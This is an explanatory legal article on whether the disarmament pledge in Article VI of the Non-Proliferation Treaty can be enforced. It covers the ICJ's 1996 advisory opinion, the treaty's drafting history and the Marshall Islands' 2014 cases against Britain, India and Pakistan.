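# Legal enforceability of reciprocal pledges in unequal arms control treaties

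## The unequal bargain and what makes a treaty promise enforceable

An unequal arms control treaty puts heavier or more exact duties on some parties than on others. Typically, the weaker states accept a limit at once, while the stronger ones keep the weapon and promise, in looser terms, to do something later. The leading example is the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them. The five that already had them kept them and agreed, along with all the other parties, to negotiate disarmament. Those five still have nuclear weapons, and the Marshall Islands, a Pacific state where the United States once tested its bombs, has argued in courts in The Hague and the United States that this breaks the promise.

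The legal problem arises whenever a few states hold a powerful technology, nuclear or otherwise, and make promises about it to the rest. The states that lead in artificial intelligence may make such promises. Most of the nuclear litigation has gone to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the main court of the United Nations, which decides disputes between consenting states and gives legal opinions to UN bodies.

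### What each side promised

The NPT came into force on 5 March 1970, and in 1995 its parties extended it indefinitely. The International Court of Justice counted 191 states that had joined in *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race* (2016), though North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). The five states that qualify are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. A state that tested later, as India did in 1974, can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which means giving up its weapons.

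Under Article II, non-nuclear-weapon states may not make nuclear weapons, receive them from anyone, or seek help in making them. Article III requires each of these states to conclude an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, and to accept its "safeguards", a system of accounting and checks meant to show that no material has gone from reactors or laboratories into bombs. The safeguards cover all nuclear material in all peaceful activities on the state's territory or under its control anywhere. The first parties had to start negotiating their agreements within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, and later ones by the day they joined. Each agreement had to take effect within eighteen months of the start of talks.

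The nuclear-weapon states have some firm duties of their own. Article I forbids them to hand nuclear weapons to anyone or to help a non-nuclear-weapon state make them. But the inspection duty in Article III does not apply to the nuclear-weapon states.

In return, the other parties got three promises. Article IV is a benefit-sharing pledge, a promise by states that hold a technology to give others access, money or know-how, usually in exchange for restraint. All parties undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful nuclear energy, and those able to help develop it are to do so, especially in countries without nuclear weapons. Article V covers the use of nuclear explosions for civil purposes such as excavation, a popular idea at the time. It is oddly specific about price, since the charge to non-nuclear-weapon states was to be as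 low as possible and exclude research and development costs.

The third promise, Article VI, is one sentence long. Each party "undertakes to pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures" for ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and for nuclear disarmament. The parties are also to negotiate a treaty on "general and complete disarmament under strict and effective international control", which would also cover conventional forces.

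Compared with Article III, Article VI has obvious gaps. Its only time limit is "an early date", which grammatically applies to ending the arms race rather than to disarmament. It specifies no measures or forum for the talks and provides for no inspections. It also binds every party, so a nuclear-weapon state accused of delay can answer that everyone else shares the duty. Roscini's *On Certain Legal Issues Arising from Article VI of the Treaty* calls it perhaps the most ambiguous provision in the NPT and notes that the nuclear-weapon states resisted including any disarmament element in the text. *The Meaning of Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* also starts from the uncertain nature and scope of the duty.

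The contrast has limits. Hood (2026), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot*, finds Articles I and II deeply ambiguous on whether states may practise nuclear sharing, in which one state stations its nuclear weapons with an ally. She thinks Article VI is the better ground for challenging the practice.

Lawyers divide promises like these into obligations of conduct and obligations of result. An obligation of conduct requires a proper effort. A state that must negotiate in good faith breaks that obligation by refusing to talk or by stalling, but not merely because the talks fail. An obligation of result requires a state to bring about a stated outcome, and trying hard is no defence. The eighteen-month deadline in Article III is an obligation of result. Article VI looks on its face like an obligation of conduct, though the ICJ read an obligation of result into it in 1996.

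Enforceability also depends on how one party's duty relates to everyone else's. An interdependent obligation is one that each party performs only if the others perform theirs. Disarmament is the usual example, since few governments would scrap their last warheads while a rival kept some. An obligation owed to all parties (*erga omnes partes*) protects an interest they hold in common, and any of them may complain of a breach without having suffered special injury. A duty can be both interdependent and owed to all parties. The common interest then increases the number of possible claimants, while interdependence makes it harder to judge one state's conduct separately from the others'.

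### Binding, with no court attached

A treaty in force binds its parties even if no court can hear a complaint about it. In domestic law, by contrast, someone who breaks a contract can be sued without agreeing to it. *Prior Consent by States to the Jurisdiction of International Courts and Tribunals* (Vermeer and Akande, 2019) explains that states must settle their disputes peacefully but may choose the means, so a state that prefers diplomacy need not accept a judge. One state can therefore be in clear breach of a promise, and the other may still have no court that can hear its claim.

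The NPT has no compromissory clause, which would send disputes about the treaty to a named court or tribunal. Dissatisfied parties have a review conference every five years, and they may withdraw on three months' notice if they decide that extraordinary events have jeopardized their "supreme interests." Adding a compromissory clause now would be very hard, because an amendment needs the approval of a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party then on the IAEA's board, and it would bind only the states that ratify it.

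Some other non-proliferation agreements do have compromissory clauses. Fry's *Legal Resolution of Nuclear Non-Proliferation Disputes* relies on them in exploring whether judges could settle such disputes, against the fairly common view that the subject is too politically sensitive for courts. A clause's value depends on its wording. Article VI of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty covers disputes and, according to FAS's *Article VI*, a commentary on the Federation of American Scientists' site, allows referral to the ICJ "by mutual consent". That adds very little, because two willing states can always go to the Court.

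National courts are another possible forum, but a US court will apply a treaty provision directly only if it is self-executing, meaning it needs no further action by Congress or the President.

### Five routes to the International Court of Justice

Four of the routes lead to a contentious case, a lawsuit between states that ends in a judgment binding on the parties to it.

The simplest way for two states to bring an existing dispute before the International Court of Justice is to sign a special agreement, as Burkina Faso and Niger did over a stretch of their border. A handbook by the Court's registry (2019) lists seventeen such cases up to the end of 2018. A state cannot use this route if its opponent refuses to sign.

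A state that joins a treaty with a compromissory clause consents in advance to suits by other parties about that treaty, even if it would rather not go to court when a dispute arises. Bonini (2026), in *The International Court of Justice*, gives the example of the convention on racial discrimination, which lets any party take a dispute about it to the Court if negotiation and the convention's own procedures have failed. Many clauses require talks first, and some let states opt out. A few treaties, such as the 1948 Pact of Bogotá among American states, exist only to settle disputes and cover a much wider range of them. Bonini, a legal officer at the Court, puts compromissory clauses alone at 38 per cent of contentious cases from 1946 to 2024, against 12 per cent for special agreements.

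A state can also make an optional clause declaration under Article 36(2) of the Court's Statute, which accepts jurisdiction over legal disputes in general with any other state that has done the same. Vermeer and Akande describe the system as a compromise between small and middle powers, which wanted the Court to have compulsory jurisdiction over every state, and the leading great powers, which wanted to decide for themselves. According to *Iceland Recognizes ICJ's Compulsory Jurisdiction* (Karsu, 2026), Iceland's declaration in February 2026 brought the number of states with declarations to 75, well under half of the UN's 193 members. Of the five nuclear-weapon states, only Britain had a declaration in force when the Marshall Islands sued in 2014.

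A declaration may also be narrower than it looks. The *Handbook on accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* (FDFA, 2014), which the Swiss foreign ministry wrote with six other governments, supplies model wording for excluding whole subjects, earlier events, or opponents who made their own declarations only shortly before suing. The opposing state can invoke these exceptions too. In 2023 Canada began to require six months' written notice before any suit. Penny (2026), in *Compulsory in Name Only*, regards the combined effect of Canada's exceptions as a withdrawal in all but name. This view is understandable, because many governments keep the right to amend their declarations at once, and six months' notice gives them ample time to do so before a suit is filed. The registry's handbook records fifteen states that had withdrawn their declarations entirely by the end of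 2018, nine of them after another state had sued them.

Consent can also come after filing. The claimant files its application, admits that the other state has not accepted jurisdiction, and invites it to do so. Since 1978, the Court has kept such applications off its list of cases until the other state agrees. By the end of 2018, this had worked twice, when France accepted jurisdiction in separate cases brought by the Republic of the Congo and Djibouti.

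The remaining route is the advisory opinion, the Court's answer to a legal question from a UN body. The General Assembly and the Security Council may ask any legal question, while other authorised bodies may ask only those that arise within their own work. A single state cannot request an opinion, so it must first win a vote in one of these bodies. The opinion is authoritative but does not itself bind states.

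No compromissory clause covers a complaint under Article VI, and both a special agreement and consent after filing depend on the accused state's willingness to be sued. The remaining routes are the optional clause, which can be used only against the few nuclear-armed states that have made declarations under it, and an advisory opinion, which is not directed against any particular state.

### Seven questions a claim must survive

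A contentious claim can fail at any of the following points. Britain raised four of them against the Marshall Islands (consent, the existence of a dispute, the absence of affected states from the case, and the usefulness of a judgment). The Court found that there was no dispute and did not rule on the rest.

1. Consent. Both states must have accepted the Court's power to decide this particular matter, by one of the routes above and with no exception in the way. China has no optional clause declaration, so nobody can sue it over Article VI unless it agrees.

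2. An existing dispute. On the day of filing, the two states must already "hold clearly opposite views" on whether one of them has met its obligations. The Court does not insist on a formal protest or a warning of the lawsuit, but the accused state must have known of the opposition, or have been unable not to know. If Fiji wrote to London that a particular warhead programme violated Article VI, and London wrote back denying it, that exchange would be good evidence of a dispute.

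3. Standing. The claimant must be a state that the law allows to complain of this breach, either because the breach injured it or because the duty is one owed to all parties. The Gambia sued Myanmar in 2019 over the alleged genocide of the Rohingya, and the Court let the case proceed although the victims were not Gambian.

4. Absent third states. Under the Monetary Gold rule, the ICJ will not decide a claim if it would first have to rule on the legal responsibility of an absent state that has not consented. The name comes from a 1954 case about gold that Germany had taken from Rome, in which Italy's claim turned on whether Albania had wronged it, and Albania was not before the Court. Interdependent obligations invite this objection, because a judge asked why one nuclear power has not disarmed may soon be looking at the conduct of the others.

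5. A standard a judge can apply. A claim is justiciable if a court that has jurisdiction can decide it by legal standards, as opposed to a judgement about what would be wise or safe. A court could readily find that a safeguards agreement missed its eighteen-month deadline, and would have a harder time naming the year in which "an early date" went by.

6. A useful remedy. The Court must be able to order or declare something that would make a practical difference between the parties. If it told one nuclear-weapon state to open disarmament talks, that state could send out the invitations, but the order would not oblige any of the others to come.

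7. Compliance afterwards. A judgment is binding and final, and the seven governments behind the FDFA handbook maintain that states usually make every effort to comply (they wrote it to encourage more states to accept the Court). Since February 2026 the Court's rules have expressly let it request and publish compliance reports on provisional measures, its interim orders, as Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, describes. States supply evidence of their own accord as well: Parliamentarians for Global Action's *International Justice Update* (2026) reports that South Africa sent the Court a dossier that August on Israel's non-compliance with orders about Gaza. If a state defies a judgment, the winner may turn to the UN Security Council under Article 94(2) of the UN Charter. The NPT's five nuclear-weapon states are also the Council's five permanent members, each with a veto, and in 1986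 the United States used its own to block a resolution calling on it to comply with a judgment that Nicaragua had won against it.

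## The 1996 advisory opinion on the duty to negotiate disarmament

On 8 July 1996 the fourteen judges of the International Court of Justice declared unanimously that there is an obligation to negotiate nuclear disarmament and to bring the negotiations to a conclusion. Nobody had asked the Court to rule on this, but it remains the Court's only ruling on what Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires.

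### How the question reached the Court

The request for the opinion grew out of the World Court Project, which an association of lawyers opposed to nuclear arms launched with several other groups in 1992, hoping that the Court would declare the threat or use of nuclear weapons illegal. *Separate Opinion of Judge Guillaume* (Guillaume, 1996) describes how hard these groups worked to get the necessary resolutions adopted. Guillaume wondered whether the requests still came from the assemblies that had adopted them, but did not pursue the point because no state had raised it.

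The campaign first succeeded at the World Health Organization (WHO). In May 1993 its assembly asked the Court whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach its obligations under international law, including the WHO constitution. The Court refused to answer, holding that the legality of nuclear weapons lay outside the WHO's work.

By then the UN General Assembly, which has a much wider remit, had put a similar question. In Resolution 49/75 K of 15 December 1994, it asked whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons is "in any circumstance permitted under international law". The preamble notes complaints at an NPT review conference about slow progress on disarmament, but the question does not mention Article VI. Twenty-eight states sent written statements on the question, among them the Marshall Islands and every nuclear-weapon state except China.

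Some states urged the Court to decline to answer, arguing among other things that a reply might harm disarmament talks. The judges voted thirteen to one to answer. According to the United Nations' official summary of the case, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the dissenter, Shigeru Oda of Japan, thought eliminating nuclear weapons was a matter for political negotiation in Geneva or New York.

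In answer to the Assembly's question, the Court found that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would "generally" be contrary to the law of armed conflict, but it could not say whether it would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this paragraph of the opinion, and President Mohammed Bedjaoui used his casting vote to carry it.

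IPPNW (2023), a physicians' organisation that helped lead the campaign, objects that a single vote on a two-part paragraph obscured what the judges thought. Three of the seven judges who voted no did so because they considered nuclear weapons illegal in every circumstance. The Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory Opinion of the International Court of Justice on Nuclear Weapons* (2026) therefore counts ten judges to four against legality. This count slightly oversimplifies the split, since Guillaume, one of the four, thought nuclear weapons compatible with the law of armed conflict only in certain extreme cases. The judges disagreed mostly about the exception for such cases.

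### From "pursue" to "conclude"

The Court turned to disarmament because it could not fully answer the question about use. Paragraph 97 of the International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) leaves open whether use would be lawful in the extreme case. Paragraph 98 then takes up "one further aspect of the question". The Court reasoned that international law suffers while states disagree about the legal status of such deadly weapons, and that complete nuclear disarmament seemed the best way to end the disagreement.

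In paragraph 99, the Court quoted Article VI and interpreted it in one sentence. It said the obligation goes beyond "a mere obligation of conduct" and is an obligation "to achieve a precise result", nuclear disarmament in all its aspects, by pursuing negotiations in good faith. The Court gave no argument for this reading. It did not discuss the word "pursue", the NPT's preamble or the drafting record, which lawyers would normally consider when a treaty's meaning is in doubt.

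In paragraph 100, the Court called the duty a "twofold obligation to pursue and to conclude negotiations". It said the obligation formally concerned the 182 states then party to the NPT. But it added that virtually all states had taken part when the General Assembly unanimously adopted resolutions on nuclear disarmament, and that realistic disarmament needs every state's cooperation.

The Court supports this conclusion in the next three paragraphs. In paragraph 101, it cites the Assembly's first resolution, of January 1946, which set up a commission to propose the elimination of atomic weapons, and a 1954 resolution that sought their total prohibition. In paragraph 102, it recalls that states must perform treaties in good faith, a principle found in the UN Charter and the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. In paragraph 103, it notes that the Security Council and the NPT's extension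 conference had both reaffirmed Article VI in 1995.

None of this justifies reading a duty to pursue negotiations as a duty to conclude them. The Security Council resolution that the Court quoted repeats the NPT's wording, urging states "to pursue negotiations in good faith". Good faith governs how a state performs a duty and cannot by itself enlarge that duty. The resolutions of 1946 and 1954 show that states wanted nuclear weapons eliminated, but both predate the NPT.

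The Court's formal answer, point 2F of its final paragraph, changes the wording once more.

| | Article VI | Paragraphs 99 and 100 | Point 2F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty | "Each of the Parties" | Formally, the 182 NPT parties | Nobody named |
| What they must do | Pursue negotiations in good faith | Pursue and conclude them | Pursue them and "bring to a conclusion" |
| What the talks are for | Effective measures on the arms race and nuclear disarmament, and a treaty on general and complete disarmament | "A precise result": nuclear disarmament in all its aspects | Negotiations "leading to" nuclear disarmament in all its aspects |
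| By when | "An early date", for ending the arms race | No date | No date |

Paragraph 99 requires states to achieve disarmament, while point 2F requires them to conclude negotiations leading to it. If the nuclear powers signed a treaty to scrap their warheads over thirty years, they would comply with point 2F on signing, but would not achieve the "precise result" required by paragraph 99 until the thirty years were up.

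Point 2F also leaves out general and complete disarmament. Nuclear-weapon states had some interest in keeping it in, because a government can then argue that it need not give up its nuclear weapons until all states give up their conventional weapons too.

### The weight of an answer nobody requested

According to the United Nations summary, the Court was advising the General Assembly, not settling a dispute between states. It therefore examined no government's negotiating record and found none in breach.

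The opinion is not binding, but Article VI binds the NPT parties regardless. If the Court read the article correctly, the parties must bring negotiations to a conclusion. That duty would come from the treaty, so a misreading by the Court could not create it.

Other courts give such readings considerable weight. In 2021 a special chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea relied on a 2019 ICJ opinion in treating Mauritius as sovereign over the Chagos Archipelago, even though Britain disputed this and was not a party to the case. An opinion can therefore support a later contentious case, especially when the Court fully explains its conclusion.

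On that test, the passage on Article VI does poorly. Ford (2007) makes the most detailed attack on it in *Interpreting Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. Christopher Ford was then the US special representative for nuclear non-proliferation, and his article also defends the American record. He calls the passage a dictum, a remark on a point the case did not raise, which carries little authority as precedent. He also suggests that the Court may have exceeded its powers, since its Statute requires whoever requests an opinion to submit "an exact statement of the question".

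Several judges had similar doubts. Vice-President Stephen Schwebel of the United States wrote in his dissent, published with the opinion (International Court of Justice, 1996), that point 2F did not respond to the Assembly's question and was dictum. Guillaume would have kept Article VI in the reasoning and out of the formal answer, because he feared that the Court had ruled *ultra petita*, beyond what the request covered. Even Weeramantry (1996), a strong opponent of nuclear weapons, accepted in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Weeramantry* that the point was "strictly outside the terms of reference", but he voted for it as a useful reminder.

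The best reply came from the Court's president, Bedjaoui (1996), who argued in *Declaration of President Bedjaoui* that the idea of ruling *ultra petita* is alien to advisory proceedings, and that disarmament is in any case closely linked to the legality of using nuclear weapons. His first point is reasonable, because the rule protects litigants from a judgment on claims that nobody made, and an advisory proceeding has no litigants. States still had reason to complain, because they had come to argue about the use of nuclear weapons, and the Court interpreted Article VI without a proper argument over its meaning.

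The unanimous vote is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the judges agreed on the wording of point 2F without agreeing on what it required. Schwebel called it an "anodyne asseveration of the obvious", provided that it meant only what Article VI already required of NPT parties. Bedjaoui read the same words as a duty on the whole world to achieve disarmament. Guillaume complained that the point tried to summarise the parties' obligations and did not do so clearly. *And now, abolition*, on the site of the British anti-nuclear campaign Trident Ploughshares, takes Schwebel's remark as a sign that he had given up linking nuclear disarmament to general disarmament, but the remark was conditional and gives that reading little support.

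### What the drafters wrote and what they refused

Ford argues that the Court misread the treaty, in addition to criticizing its procedure. He points out that the drafters wrote firm obligations in Articles I to III, and could have used the word "conclude" had they wanted to require states to conclude negotiations. They wrote "pursue" instead, which allows for a state that tries honestly and fails, perhaps because others act in bad faith.

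Ford finds support in the preamble, where the parties declare an "intention" to end the arms race. They also hope that easing international tension will make it easier to eliminate nuclear arsenals under a treaty on general and complete disarmament. To him, this suggests that the drafters expected nuclear weapons to be eliminated last, once the world had become safer, and that all states share responsibility for making it safer.

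The drafting history also mostly favours him. *Disarmament as Politics* (Harries, 2015), a Chatham House study, recounts it from the records of the Geneva disarmament committee that negotiated the text. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union introduced identical drafts with nothing resembling Article VI. India, Sweden and others had wanted a package deal that tied non-proliferation to specific steps, such as a complete test ban and an end to the production of bomb material. The nuclear powers answered that this would make any treaty impossible.

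Mexico then proposed the phrase about pursuing negotiations in good faith. Its ambassador, Jorge Castañeda, called the duty an "imperfect obligation" and told his colleagues that insisting on specific measures would amount to opposing a non-proliferation treaty. Late in the talks, Sweden conceded that a legal duty to reach agreement would "hardly be feasible". The superpowers added a disarmament article to their draft in January 1968, and the committee settled the article's wording that March.

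Sweden's concession is the most damaging evidence against the Court's reading, because Sweden was one of the keenest advocates of disarmament and still dropped a duty to reach agreement as legally unworkable. Much of the remaining record is less conclusive than Ford suggests. It shows negotiators refusing to list particular measures, which they could have done while still accepting a duty to agree on something. The Vienna Convention also makes drafting records a secondary aid for confirming a reading or resolving an ambiguity.

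The best-known argument for the other side is a 2011 book by Daniel Joyner, a law professor at the University of Alabama. Joyner sees the NPT as a quid pro quo contract with three equal purposes, according to an Arms Control Association review that accuses him of choosing his facts selectively. The nuclear powers' early drafts dealt only with non-proliferation. Negotiators added the articles on peaceful use and disarmament when the other states joined the talks.

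Harries agrees that too few states might have signed without Article VI. Fred Mulley, a British minister, told the Geneva committee that the treaty would not last without some progress in disarmament. But Article VI could be essential to the bargain and still be a weak promise. Harries thinks most non-nuclear states accepted its vague wording because they feared the spread of nuclear weapons more than they resented the inequality.

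Joyner also made an argument that does not depend on the Court's reading. In a debate with Ford hosted by the Carnegie Endowment (2011), he said that the nuclear-weapon states had so far negotiated arms control rather than disarmament, and were therefore in breach. On this argument, they have failed to make the required effort. Talks on how many warheads two rivals may keep are arguably not talks on giving them up, even if both sides take part sincerely.

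Ford answered that Article VI requires no specific steps and denied any breach. But in his prepared remarks, *Misinterpreting the NPT*, he called Joyner's argument the best legal case yet made for the opposing views. In his 2007 article, he had counted large reductions in arsenals, including unilateral ones, as evidence of good faith. Ford and Joyner partly disagreed about what counts as pursuing disarmament, and a judge would have to settle that question even if Ford is right that Article VI demands only effort.

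### Concluding a treaty when others must agree

Ford thinks the Court's reading is incoherent when applied to individual states, because no state can conclude a treaty by itself. A government obliged to bring talks to a conclusion might have to accept any dubious proposal put to it, or sign with partners it had good reason to distrust. He allows that, at most, the NPT parties could be in breach collectively.

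Suppose Britain proposed a draft treaty for the verified elimination of nuclear weapons, offered inspections and attended every session, while Russia refused to come. A strict obligation of result would put Britain in breach as much as Russia, which seems absurd, whereas an obligation of conduct would put only Russia in breach. If the parties were responsible as a group, a claimant would have no suitable defendant, because the ICJ hears cases against individual states.

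Older case law suggests a more workable meaning. In 1931 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, considered Lithuania and Poland's duty to negotiate over a railway line. It held that they had to pursue the talks as far as possible with a view to concluding agreements, but did not have to reach one. In 1969, in a dispute over the North Sea continental shelf, the ICJ added that negotiations must be meaningful, which they are not if one side insists on its position and will not consider changing it.

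On this approach, "bring to a conclusion" describes what a negotiator must sincerely try to do. A government would break the duty by prolonging preliminary talks for decades or by refusing to discuss elimination at all, but not merely because a rival walked out. This is probably the most defensible reading of point 2F, but it fits badly with paragraph 99, where the Court stated that the duty goes beyond conduct.

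A court can easily see that disarmament has not happened, but this does not show which state is at fault for failing to meet an obligation of result. An obligation of conduct allows a judge to single out one state, but usually only by inferring its motives. Ford accepts that assessing a government's seriousness is "necessarily subjective", and asks what country would admit to negotiating in bad faith.

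He admits that his own test has awkward results. A state that sincerely sought negotiations would comply even while building warheads as fast as it could, whereas a state that ended an arms race without negotiations technically might not.

Ford adds that a strict standard would also put most non-nuclear states in breach, since they have made little visible effort towards general and complete disarmament. That would embarrass a non-nuclear state that brought a claim, but it would hardly excuse a state with thousands of warheads. Ford himself sees little use in making states without nuclear weapons negotiate with one another about eliminating such weapons.

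### States outside the treaty

India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined the NPT, so Article VI does not bind them as a treaty, but customary international law might bind them to the same duty. A customary rule arises when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it, and it binds states without their signature.

The Court declared in point 2F that an obligation "exists" without naming who owes it, which leaves room for such a rule. In paragraph 100, it wrote that the duty "formally" concerns the NPT parties, then immediately discussed the rest of the world's states. But it did not describe the duty as customary in any of these paragraphs.

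Bedjaoui thought that one could "go beyond" the Court's conclusion and assert a general obligation, valid against every state, to negotiate disarmament and achieve it. In his view, fifty years of at least formal unanimity had made this obligation customary. His phrasing suggests that the Court itself had not gone that far. Judge Carl-August Fleischhauer of Germany also endorsed a general obligation of states, according to the United Nations summary. Schwebel objected that nobody in the proceedings had argued for such a duty. He wrote that if point 2F did extend to states outside the NPT, it would be a "dubious holding".

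The evidence for a customary rule is mixed. The General Assembly had called year after year for a ban on using nuclear weapons, but in the same opinion the Court declined to find a customary ban because many states still relied on deterrence. The disarmament resolutions it cited were stronger evidence because they were unanimous. Yet a government can vote for a distant goal without thinking it has accepted a legal duty, and Guillaume thought the Court gave Assembly resolutions too much weight in general.

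State practice offers less support. By Ford's figures, the Soviet arsenal peaked at 36,300 weapons in 1980, ten years after the NPT came into force. Later talks between Washington and Moscow are also weak evidence of custom, since the treaty already obliged both governments to negotiate. A customary duty to seek disarmament is therefore arguable, but a duty to achieve it is considerably harder to defend. The Marshall Islands relied on custom when it sued India and Pakistan in 2014, but the Court dismissed those cases without deciding whether such a duty exists.

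### Thirty years of resolutions

Falk (1997), in *Nuclear Weapons, International Law and the World Court*, considered point 2F more significant than the opinion's general statements about the law of war, which the nuclear-weapon states had not contested. He saw it as apparent common ground between nuclear and non-nuclear states, but the General Assembly soon showed that they agreed on little.

In December 1996 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 51/45 M, which welcomed the opinion and called for multilateral negotiations to begin in 1997 on a convention to prohibit and eliminate nuclear weapons. The vote was 115 to 22, with 32 abstentions. The talks did not begin, and the Assembly has adopted a similar resolution every year since. The United States, Britain, France and Russia have generally voted against these resolutions, while China, India and Pakistan have generally voted in favour.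 A vote in favour commits a nuclear-armed state to very little as long as its rivals refuse to negotiate.

States were already divided before the Court gave its opinion. In December 1995 the General Assembly voted by 108 to 27 for a convention banning the use of nuclear weapons, with China in favour, Russia abstaining and the other three nuclear-weapon states against. Oda set out these votes in his dissent and observed that repeating the resolution for fourteen sessions had achieved nothing (International Court of Justice, 1996). Supporters of disarmament could now quote a sentence from the opinion, but it is hard to find a nuclear-weapon state that changed its policy because of it.

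Lawyers disagree about whether such repetition has any legal value. Dissenting from a 2016 judgment of the International Court of Justice, Judge Antônio Cançado Trindade discussed the follow-up resolutions under the heading of *opinio juris*, the belief that the law requires a practice, which is one of the two elements of customary law. It is difficult to infer that belief from the resolutions, however, because four of the five nuclear-weapon states have kept voting against them.

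In his article, Ford, an American official, responded to the opinion itself. He dismissed readings that would require disarmament as "mere political exhortations" or misunderstandings, and described the American record under Article VI as excellent. He also worried that other governments were using the alleged American breach as an excuse for not enforcing the ban on new nuclear arsenals. His concern shows that an accusation under Article VI can have political effects even when no court can hear it.

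The campaigners have continued to use the opinion. For its thirtieth anniversary, in July 2026, the Peace and Health Blog published an article by a participant in the original campaign, who credits the opinion with helping to produce the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The participant argues that the Court found no comprehensive ban in existing law and also confirmed a duty to negotiate. States acted on both findings in 2016, when the Assembly voted to open negotiations. They adopted the treaty in July 2017, and it came into force in January 2021.

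The negotiations came twenty years after the opinion, and other factors helped bring them about. In 2015, Harries described growing momentum behind conferences on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons, and attributed it more to the anxieties of Western states than to the non-aligned countries that had traditionally pressed for disarmament. The negotiations were concluded, but among states that had no nuclear weapons to give up. Britain voted against the 2016 resolution, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty.

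## The Marshall Islands against the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan

In 1996 the International Court of Justice declared that states have a duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament, but it did not examine whether any government had fulfilled that duty. On 24 April 2014 the Marshall Islands filed separate applications with the Court against the nine states it believed to have nuclear weapons. It accused each of them of failing to negotiate nuclear disarmament and an end to the arms race.

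### Nine applications and three cases

The nine states were Britain, China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Britain, India and Pakistan had optional clause declarations in force, as did the Marshall Islands, which had deposited its own exactly a year before it sued. The International Court of Justice therefore entered the cases against those three states on its list. The Marshall Islands invited each of the other six governments to accept jurisdiction for its case against them. None did, and those applications went no further.

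The United States repeatedly tested nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958, and the Court accepted that this history gave the Marshall Islands "special reasons for concern" about disarmament. But it still had to establish the Court's jurisdiction like any other claimant.

A state with no judge of its own nationality on the Court may choose a judge for its case. The Marshall Islands chose Mohammed Bedjaoui, who was the Court's president in 1996 and had interpreted its opinion of that year as imposing a duty on the whole world to achieve disarmament.

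India told the Court in a June 2014 letter that the Court had no jurisdiction, and did not attend a first meeting on procedure. It later filed a written defence and sent lawyers to the hearings. Britain filed preliminary objections in June 2015, which suspended proceedings on the merits, that is, on whether it had broken the law. At the hearings in March 2016, the parties therefore argued only about whether the Court could hear the cases.

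### The claims and Britain's objections

The Marshall Islands based its case against Britain on both Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and customary law. Its two main complaints under each were that Britain had failed to pursue disarmament negotiations and bring them to a conclusion, and that it was improving its nuclear weapons and planning to keep them indefinitely instead of negotiating an end to the arms race. The Marshall Islands added that this conduct showed a lack of good faith.

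Its last, more unusual complaint was that Britain was "effectively preventing" most non-nuclear states from doing their part under Article VI. This anticipates an objection Ford had made in 2007, that a strict reading of the article would put those states in breach too. If Britain and others blocked the talks, the non-nuclear states could hardly be held responsible for the lack of them.

India and Pakistan have never joined the NPT, so the claims against them rested on customary international law alone. To win, the Marshall Islands would first have had to prove that a customary duty to negotiate disarmament exists. In the Indian case, the International Court of Justice recorded an accusation that India was expanding and improving its nuclear forces.

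The Marshall Islands asked the Court to order Britain to comply with its obligations within one year of the judgment. The only step it specified was to pursue good-faith negotiations aimed at a convention on nuclear disarmament, "by initiation if necessary". It asked for a similar order against India.

Britain raised five objections:

1. When the Marshall Islands filed its application, there was no "justiciable dispute" between the two states.
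2. An exception in the states' optional clause declarations excluded the case.
3. A further exception in those declarations also excluded it.
4. The case engaged the essential interests of absent states, especially the other nuclear powers.
5. A judgment would have no practical consequence.

Vice-President Yusuf was puzzled by the word "justiciable" in the first objection. In *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Yusuf*, Yusuf (2016) called it a "legal relic" from the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when lawyers described political disputes, or disputes that a judgment would not really settle, as non-justiciable. He suspected that Britain had revived the term because the case was about nuclear disarmament. The judges did not address whether a court could properly decide such a subject, if that was Britain's point. Yusuf thought this was a missed opportunity, since the Court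 could at least have pointed to the list of legal disputes in Article 36(2) of its Statute.

### Why the Court found no dispute

The Court considered only the first of Britain's five objections. Under its Statute, the Court decides disputes, which it has defined since 1924 as disagreements on a point of law or fact, or conflicts of legal views or interests.

Britain argued that a state must notify its opponent of a claim before a dispute can exist. It relied on articles about state responsibility drafted by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The Court rejected this argument because the articles do not deal with the jurisdiction of courts. A state suing under the optional clause need not give notice, negotiate or make a formal protest first, unless one of the declarations requires it.

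But the Court set a condition that is hard to meet without some kind of notice. The evidence must show that the respondent "was aware, or could not have been unaware" that the applicant positively opposed its views. In principle, the evidence must show this as of the day the applicant files its case. The Court reasoned that a respondent would otherwise have no chance to react to a complaint before facing a lawsuit over it.

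The Marshall Islands admitted that it had never raised the matter with Britain directly, although senior British officials had visited the islands before the case. It relied on the public record instead.

The Marshall Islands first cited a speech by its foreign minister at a UN meeting on nuclear disarmament on 26 September 2013. He urged the nuclear-weapon states to "intensify efforts to address their responsibilities" in moving towards disarmament. The Court read this as an appeal, not an accusation, because a request for more effort implies that some effort is already under way. The speech also did not mention the duty to negotiate. *Separate Opinion of Judge Tomka* disagrees with the Court's conclusion that no dispute existed, but accepts its analysis of this speech.

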